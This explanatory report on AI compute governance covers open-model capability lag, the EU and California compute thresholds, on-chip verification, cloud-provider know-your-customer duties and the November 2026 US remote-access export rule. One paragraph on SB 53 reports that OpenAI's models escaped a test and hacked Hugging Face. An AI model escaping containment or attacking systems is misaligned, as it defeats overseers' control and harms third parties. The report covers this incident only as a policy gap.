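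Whether the lag matters depends on what someone wants to do. Writing a convincing fraudulent email takes a fixed level of ability, so once a model on a laptop can do it, a better model in a data centre does not change that. Breaking into a well-defended network depends more on how the attacker's abilities compare with the defenders'. If the defenders have a model six months newer than the attacker's, they may find and fix the weaknesses first.

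### Test scores and real work

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, sometimes by training on similar questions, but tests with private questions are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

A change to the Intelligence Index in October 2026 had a similar result. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved 60 percent of the index to tests with private questions or answers and added harder coding and scientific work. The gap between the best closed and open models widened from 3 points to 12. The new kinds of task and the private questions may both have contributed, but the totals alone don't show how much each did.

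Epoch AI suspects that small models are especially likely to be tuned to benchmarks. If their lag is about four months longer on private tests, as it is for open models in general, it would be 10 to 16 months rather than 6 to 12. This is a rough guess, but it is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

Small models also store fewer facts. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of −42 on a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, while a much larger model from the same Qwen family scored −30 and GPT-5 scored −10. More reasoning does not help much with a fact that the model never stored, although a search tool might. Qwen3.5 27B still beat GPT-5 by 55 to 46 on a combined score for agent tasks. A model that someone runs at home might therefore program well but be unreliable on dates and names.

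Qwen3.8 27B shows how much the choice of test matters. In August, Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model scored one point below both GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. A model so much smaller is unlikely to be able to do nearly everything the larger ones can, but it can evidently do much of what the index then measured.

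Most evidence from practical work is about large open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that few people did valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made closed models profitable. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the older GLM-5.2 and found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier.

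### Long tasks on a home computer

AISI's results suggest that the lag grows with the length of the task. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

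A home user who runs a smaller model faces two further limits, the first of which is memory. Epoch AI assumed a conversation of 8,000 tokens, but notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which increases the cache from 6.6 to about 15 GiB. That leaves room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. EXAONE 4.0 would no longer fit unless the user compressed the cache or accepted a slower set-up.

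The second is time. Qwen3.5 27B wrote 98 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index in April. At 50 tokens a second, a plausible speed for one user on a gaming card, that would take almost 23 days. With reasoning turned off, it wrote 25 million tokens, which would take about six days, but its score fell from 42 to 37. A single answer of 20,000 tokens takes less than seven minutes on the same card, so a patient user can still get a lot done.

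People can even run models that do not fit in memory, but slowly. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs a 1.5 TB model on a computer with 25 GB of memory, so most of the weights have to stay on a slower drive. Kimi K3 uses about 52 GB of weights for each token at 4 bits. A fast home drive reads perhaps 7 GB a second, so each token would take about seven seconds if the computer had to reread all those weights from the drive. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about an hour, and an agent task of a million tokens would take nearly three months.

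Renting is usually easier than buying hardware. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who wants an open model for long tasks therefore has little financial reason to buy a graphics card, although they may have other reasons to run the model at home.

### When models of the Claude Mythos class might spread

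Forecasts that extend a trend line have a poor record here. In June 2026 the AI company Doubleword fitted a line to the gap on one benchmark and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December (*Prediction*, 2026), though it warned that one benchmark might not give the whole picture. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on 3 December.

Osman (2026) predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. Qwen3.8 27B had almost achieved this already, as measured by the Intelligence Index that Willison quoted in August. Eighteen months may be more realistic for matching GLM-5.2 on factual knowledge or long tasks.

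It is harder to date an open-weight equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. With Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months, one would run on a gaming card between October 2026 and April 2027, or as late as August 2027 with the allowance for private tests. Epoch AI's October result placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of March or April, so GLM-5.3 may have been close to Mythos Preview or just short of it.

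AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability. The lag is an average over a period in which abilities mostly rose in smaller steps. If Mythos Preview's abilities came from a much larger training run, developers with fewer chips could need longer than usual to match it, and getting a matching model to run on a gaming card could take longer still.

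## Rules on large data centres and training runs

A rule on training can apply before a model's abilities spread to hardware that people own. The European Union and California both use training-compute thresholds to decide which models their rules cover.

### How a training-compute threshold works

A developer can estimate before training whether a run will exceed a threshold:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

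The 6 is an approximation. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the sum is:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the same figure, which Meta reported. It is almost four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

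For a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3, only the parameters active for each token count towards training compute. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a third of Llama's total, although Kimi K3 has nearly seven times as many parameters overall.

Lawmakers must also decide which computation to include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, notes that there is no agreed standard for this. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU also counts later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. California counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes the developer makes. A model that falls just under a threshold when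 only the final pre-training run is counted may therefore exceed it under these rules.

### What the EU and California require

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties add to those that apply to all general-purpose models. The threshold was in force in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training*.

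California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets thresholds for training compute and developer revenue. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

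| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with lower revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and review it yearly | No | Yes |
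| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models inside the company | No | Yes |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation of the reporting and planning duties | No | Yes |

Under SB 53, a developer has 24 hours to tell the authorities about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies with revenue of $500 million or less avoid most of the paperwork, but a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model, whatever its developer's revenue. Llama 3.1 405B falls below that threshold, so it is not a frontier model even though Meta's revenue is far above $500 million.

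The two laws also differ in who can see the information. *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that California requires developers to publish their transparency reports, whereas similar duties under the EU Act involve disclosure to regulators.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier*, a report by the American Enterprise Institute think tank. The federal government has no comparable threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

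In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company, which had opposed the law, then asked for a stronger version.

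The definitions probably explain the gap. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A hack that injures nobody and does modest damage can easily fall outside all of these. A lower compute threshold would not have helped, because it would have covered more models without changing which events count.

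California still has to decide much of how the law will work. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the state's choices include which companies to cover and how much detail to demand in their plans. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, including the 10²⁶ figure, but only the legislature can change them.

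### Why the thresholds reach only large sites

Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak. The number of chips needed to reach California's threshold in 90 days is then:

chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. If the chips ran at 30 percent of peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues assumed, the answer would be about 43,000 chips.

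The next table applies the same calculation to the EU threshold and to four models whose training compute Rahman lists. The developers reported the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, and Epoch AI estimated the other two. The last column uses Erdil's rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Threshold or model | Training FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | Chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | $5 million |
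| **EU AI Act threshold** | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | $14 million |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,800 | $29 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | $53 million |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 | $92 million |
| **SB 53 threshold** | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $139 million |

The rent leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, so the real cost of developing such a model is higher.

By Epoch AI's estimate, even GPT-5 fell below California's threshold. Newer models may well exceed it, because the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

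Smaller owners are far below both thresholds. A hospital with 15 H100s, enough to run a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, would need about 53 years of non-stop training to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Running a finished model does not count towards the total, so the hospital can download Llama 3.1 405B and use it for years without getting closer to either threshold.

### How power use and satellite images reveal a site

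Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 32,000 of them draw up to about 22 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is the average electricity use of more than 18,000 American homes. The site needs a substantial grid connection, which the electricity company already meters. Satellite photographs can show the building, the substation and the rooftop cooling equipment, and infrared images can show the heat from the site. For these reasons, Rahman concludes that developers cannot hide frontier-scale data centres.

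An inspector can also reverse the earlier calculation to estimate the most computation a site could have done. The inspector divides the site's power by the power per chip to get a rough number of chips, then multiplies that by each chip's speed and the time. A site with 22 megawatts for its chips could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

The result does not show whether the chips were training an AI model, answering chatbot users, or running a climate simulation or a financial model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection today, but found no published study of how often it would misclassify other work as AI training. Regulators would need that figure before accusing anyone based on power use.

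Power monitoring also becomes less informative for smaller runs. Training BLOOM, an open-weight model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and used some 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That load would not stand out in an industrial area.

In practice, regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. The same paper found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check reported training compute. Power data and satellite images could expose a large undeclared site, which inspectors could then visit. The paper rates such inspections as possible now, although they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

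### A proposal to register small clusters

Scher and co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, proposed much stricter limits in 2025. As Rahman describes it, their international agreement would do the following:

- ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and fine-tuning above 10²³
- allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but monitor it
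- require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and monitor those clusters too.

The EU and California let a developer exceed their thresholds if it meets certain duties, whereas this agreement would forbid training above its own. Every model in the table above, including DeepSeek-V3, took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 320 H100s for 90 days. Renting the chips would cost $1.4 million, which many universities and start-ups could afford. The same run would take about five years on a cluster of 16 H100s.

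The new proposal's limit on computing clusters is more than 6,000 times lower than the one in the earlier Executive Order 14110. The order also called for reports on clusters, but only above 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at their rated speed.

Registration at that level would cover some organisations that only run models. The 12 H100s that Solaiman and colleagues calculated for running Llama 3.1 405B would fall just below the limit. A company that hosts Kimi K3 on eight servers with eight modern chips each would have to register, even if it had never trained a model.

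The main argument for such a low limit is that it would still work if training became more efficient. If developers learn to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of today's compute, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP will still cover a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now. But the limit also burdens everyone else with a medium-sized cluster. Puri, the RAND researcher who measured how quickly models shrink, warns that thresholds low enough to stop attacks with small AI systems would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

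Sixteen H100s cost about $400,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues reported, which puts them well beyond the consumer-scale hardware that Sastry and colleagues would exempt. It is probably harder to settle whether governments would agree to monitor every such cluster and to stop building more capable models. Rahman also found through modelling that spreading training over many small sites weakens rules based on cluster size.

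### Mechanisms built into chips

Some proposals would use chips to help enforce the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, checking or enforcing rules, many of them on the chip. It rates a mechanism "near-term" if engineers could build it without new fundamental research, and "requires R&D" if it is plausible but nobody has a working prototype.

| Mechanism | Purpose | Readiness |
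|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Track each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Location check in software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | Do the same against a determined owner | Requires R&D |
| Operation counter | Measure how much computing a chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Secure record of the workload | Prove what a chip ran without revealing the data | Requires R&D |
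| Off-switch | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Requires R&D |
| Limit on links between chips, built into the chip | Prevent owners from assembling large clusters | Speculative |
| Approval by several parties | Block a training run unless all of them sign | Speculative |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which shows that the answer came from that chip. No signal travels faster than light, so:

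greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location further. Brass and Aarne, whose work the paper cites, estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

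CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious. It calls the cost of location checks feasible but "non-trivial" and warns that people have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. CSET still thinks the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It recommends combining them with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers.

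A counter would be more useful for training thresholds because it could check a developer's reported FLOP directly. The H100 already has operation counters, but they were built for debugging, and the software that controls the chip can access them. One design for a secure version uses 10,000 small security blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, for a total of less than 400 million, or under 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

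The counters would therefore fit on the chip, but they may take too long to introduce. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. Even if work started today, regulators would have to wait until at least 2032. By then, China or others may be making more advanced chips of their own and could leave the counters out.

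The politics of an off-switch are even harder, because whoever controls the licences, most likely the United States, could disable another country's data centres. The paper suggests requiring several governments to agree before a shutdown, though nobody has worked out such a system in detail. It also argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof if inspectors can find evidence of tampering, as in nuclear verification.

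### American legislation on chip location

The US Congress is considering location checks on advanced chips to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip these chips with a mechanism that helps reveal illegal diversion.

That mechanism need not be in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, which lists "periodic on-site audits" as one option. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and would have up to a year after the law passed to impose the first requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. This seems right, and the Commerce Department could presumably require random inspections when it writes the detailed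 rules.

The industry disagrees about whether the technology works. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

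On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included three chip measures and could go to a House vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). One of the three is the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts to* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

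If passed, the Act would cover only exported chips, so it wouldn't help anyone check a training run in Texas. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because people abroad can rent it over the internet.

### Is training compute a good proxy for risk?

Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A specialised model that helps to design viruses, for example, can be dangerous after relatively little training, while a huge general model may be harmless in most people's hands.

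*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts much of this criticism but defends thresholds as a first filter. Large training runs tend to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the FLOP before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Regulators can then use the estimate to choose which models to examine, and capability tests to decide what happens next.

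The article's own evidence shows that those tests are necessary, because a developer who knows only a model's training compute cannot tell which new abilities it will have. A model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute.

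Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake for a filter than catching a harmless one. The law may not require any tests of the dangerous model, whereas the developer of the harmless one only pays for some unnecessary tests and paperwork. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest for models below the threshold. Lawmakers can add lower thresholds for particular fields, as Executive Order 14110 did with a limit of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but they have to know in advance which fields are dangerous.

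Thresholds also don't count the compute used for inference. *Beyond Training* gives the hypothetical example of an ability that normally needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training, but only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers. The smaller run would fall below both the EU and the Californian thresholds. The paper still considers thresholds a useful first screen, provided that other rules cover what happens after training. SB 53 already does a little of this by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their frontier models internally. Controls on companies that offer models as a service could do more.

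Improving algorithmic efficiency is the most serious problem for any fixed compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the training compute every nine months would. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years and 10²⁴ in five.

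The largest training runs keep growing. If their compute doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in 20 months, and a threshold that once covered only the few largest models soon covers many ordinary ones. For this reason, Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for updating it automatically.

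It is hard to fix both problems with one threshold. Raising it keeps the rules aimed at the frontier but exempts models that match last year's most dangerous ones. Lowering it covers those models, but also many developers who pose little risk. California's yearly review leans towards the frontier, since the definition is meant to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The law also states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that California may then need further legislation.

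Defenders reply that requiring developers to test frontier models can still give companies and governments time to prepare for a dangerous ability before it appears in cheaper models. Open models are only a few months behind frontier models on many tests, which may be enough time to fix known software flaws, but probably not to build new defences against a pathogen.

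## Duties on companies that rent out computing power

Regulators mostly have to rely on developers to report how much compute they used. If a developer rented its chips, the cloud provider also has a record of who paid, how many chips they had and for how long. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud providers should therefore act as go-betweens for AI regulators. Governments already use banks in this way to watch for money laundering, and airlines to check passengers' identities.

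The approach is efficient because one provider serves many AI companies, and far fewer firms can supply compute on this scale than offer bank accounts. Providers can also sort customers by size. Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply only when a customer rents enough chips to train a frontier model or run one on a large scale, so most customers would be unaffected.

Renting out a chip also gives a company more control over its use than selling it does. A manufacturer can rarely get a chip back after a sale, but a provider can restrict or shut off rented compute at any stage, as *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out.

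### The four roles of a cloud provider

A start-up that rented 20,000 H100s for 90 days would have roughly enough computing power to train a model with GPT-5's estimated compute. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider could secure the system, keep records, verify what the customer does and enforce the rules.

Cloud providers have to guard the building, update the machines' basic software and keep customers' work separate. Customers have to protect their own accounts and data. Heim and colleagues think that good practice on both sides stops most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Security matters for every later rule because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on other hardware.

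Record keeping takes little extra effort because providers already need most of the information for billing. Heim and colleagues would often have the provider hold the records until a government requests them under existing law, for example with a warrant. For very large training runs, the law could require providers to report without being asked. The records also help investigators find out who ran a system that caused an accident.

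Verification requires the provider to check what the customer claims. A start-up might declare that it will train several small models, none of them above a training-compute threshold. The provider would compare this claim with the chips' activity. If they did not match, it could ask for an explanation, as a bank does with a suspicious payment, or refer the case to the regulator.

Enforcement could begin with the provider refusing to supply chips until the start-up proves that it has notified the government of the training run. Later, the provider could reduce the number of chips, stop a particular job or close the account. Closing an account is easy because providers already do it for other reasons. Blocking one particular model is much harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it.

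### How billing and usage data reveal a workload

A provider can work out the most computation a customer could have done, much as an inspector can from a site's power use, but the bill gives the exact number of chips. For 1,000 H100s running at peak speed for 30 days, the sum is:

1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so nothing the customer ran on those chips alone could have crossed it.

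The result is less clear for the start-up with 20,000 chips. At peak speed, the chips could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is above California's threshold of 10²⁶. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak, they would do about 6 × 10²⁵, which is below it. To tell whether the start-up had crossed the threshold, the provider would need measurements of how hard the chips worked, such as their power use or the data flowing through their memory.

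Similar measurements can help identify the type of work. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. A chatbot service continually receives questions and sends answers over the internet. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found about each kind of data.

| Data | Do providers collect it? | What it helps to show | Can customers disguise it? |
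|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, they can falsify much of it |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes | The largest possible workload, and its likely type | Hardly, or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Size and type of workload | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| Activity of chips and memory inside each machine | Some do | Size and type of workload | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
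| Code, training data and settings | No | Exactly what the customer ran | Providers normally cannot look |

Research on classifying workloads automatically is encouraging but limited. One group trained software on more than 3,000 workloads from an MIT computing centre, and it could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues expect customers' workloads to vary more, and warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

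Suppose a provider checks 1,000 workloads, 10 of which are training runs that customers must legally report. Software that is wrong 5 percent of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs, but also about 50 of the other 990 workloads, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by first using its billing records to rule out customers with too few chips for a reportable run.

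### What the provider cannot see

Billing and usage data do not show what a model learned or what its developer wants to do with it. A provider might see that a customer trained a large model for two months but not be able to tell whether the training data included virus genomes or whether the customer ran a required safety test.

Heim and colleagues reject reading customers' files as unacceptable, though it would answer some of these questions. They prefer confidential computing, in which a sealed-off part of the chip runs the work and can sign a statement about it. A developer could use this to prove that a model had passed a given test without revealing its weights. The H100 already has this feature, but when Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested this use of it in commercial data centres.

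A customer can also hide the size of a training run by splitting it among providers, much as criminals split a large bank transfer into amounts too small to trigger a report. A developer might train a model for a month with each of three providers, moving the unfinished weights from one to the next. With 32,000 H100s each month, the total would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but each provider would see only a third of it.

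Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total. Each of the three companies would then notice a customer computing fast enough to cross the threshold within 90 days. They would still miss the developer if it used all three at once, with about 10,700 chips from each. To detect that, the providers would have to report in a common format, and someone would have to add up the figures.

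### The 2024 proposal for checking foreign customers

Proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute predate *Governing Through the Cloud*. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim recommended that the US government introduce such rules for companies supplying AI compute. They noted that Microsoft had already proposed something similar.

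The government's own version came in January 2024 and was much broader. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, however little they rented. Before opening an account, a provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name, address and the places from which it will use the service
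- payment details, an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, with dates and times
- the same kind of information about anyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it.

The provider would keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. American customers would be exempt, but the provider would first have to establish that they were American. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

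Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to run the same checks, an effect the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin described in *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*. A clinic in Sydney that rented one small server from a local reseller could have to provide its owners' details to satisfy an American rule.

In 2023, a US advisory committee on telecommunications security had criticised checks on all foreign customers as ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers' competitiveness. Microsoft supported know-your-customer checks in principle but also objected to the proposal. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that the company asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements".

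The department does not appear to have finished the rule, which the AGORA collection of AI laws lists as proposed but not enacted. The rule was meant to carry out two executive orders: Executive Order 14110, since revoked, and a 2021 order on foreign cyberattacks. The 2021 order could in principle still support the identity checks.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

American export controls originally focused on where chips were shipped. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent one in another country. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would extend export-control law to this kind of remote use.

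The Commerce Department has since acted under its existing powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule applies to data centres that supply more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips needs a licence if they know that such a data centre will use them. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that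 something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking.

Legally, the rule controls the movement and use of chips rather than the sale of computing time. Suppose a Japanese company buys 5,000 H100s and rents them to Japanese customers. If it later decides to rent 1,000 of them to a company from Shanghai, it needs a licence for this change of use, even though the chips stay where they are and the original seller is not involved. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

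In practice, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its large customers. That makes the rule a kind of know-your-customer (KYC) requirement, but its purpose is to limit the compute available to particular countries. The data centre doesn't have to ask whether a customer is training a dangerous model, and a company from London or Ohio can train one without triggering the rule.

There may also be a gap inside the United States. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia may fall outside the rule, because the Bureau described the problem as data centres in third countries and the licence is for exports and transfers abroad.

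### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6

A data centre could provide the listed companies with up to 757 H100s, or 378 chips with twice the H100's TPP, without exceeding the limit. The word "aggregate" suggests that the limit applies to the total supplied to all such companies, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would probably exceed it together.

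Renting 758 H100s for 90 days costs about $3.3 million at Erdil's price of $2 an hour per chip. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier training examples, the chips can do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. They would need about four months to match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, just over a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. The limit is therefore far below the size of a current frontier training run.

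Unlike a training-compute threshold, the rule also covers chips that only run finished models. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model with 753 billion parameters, fits on a server with eight H100s. A Chinese company with 758 chips could run 94 copies, each answering many users at once. That would be enough for a sizeable online service, so the rule restricts Chinese companies' ability to sell AI abroad as well as to train it.

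The rule counts the computing power of "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips between them. Data centers are linked if a network connects them so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose an operator supplies 500 H100s to Chinese customers at one site (7.9 million TPP) and 400 at another (6.3 million TPP). Each site is below the limit, but if they are linked, the total is about 14.3 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the compute for these customers from everyone else's.

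A customer might have more success by renting from unrelated companies. Five data centres with 700 H100s each would supply 3,500 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days if the customer could train one model across all of them. Connecting the sites for that purpose might make them "linked", but it is unclear how the operator of one site would know about the others. Running finished models is easier to spread out because separate copies do not need to communicate.

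Data centres that already supplied more than the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which should matter to any operator that expects to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so some operators may challenge them.

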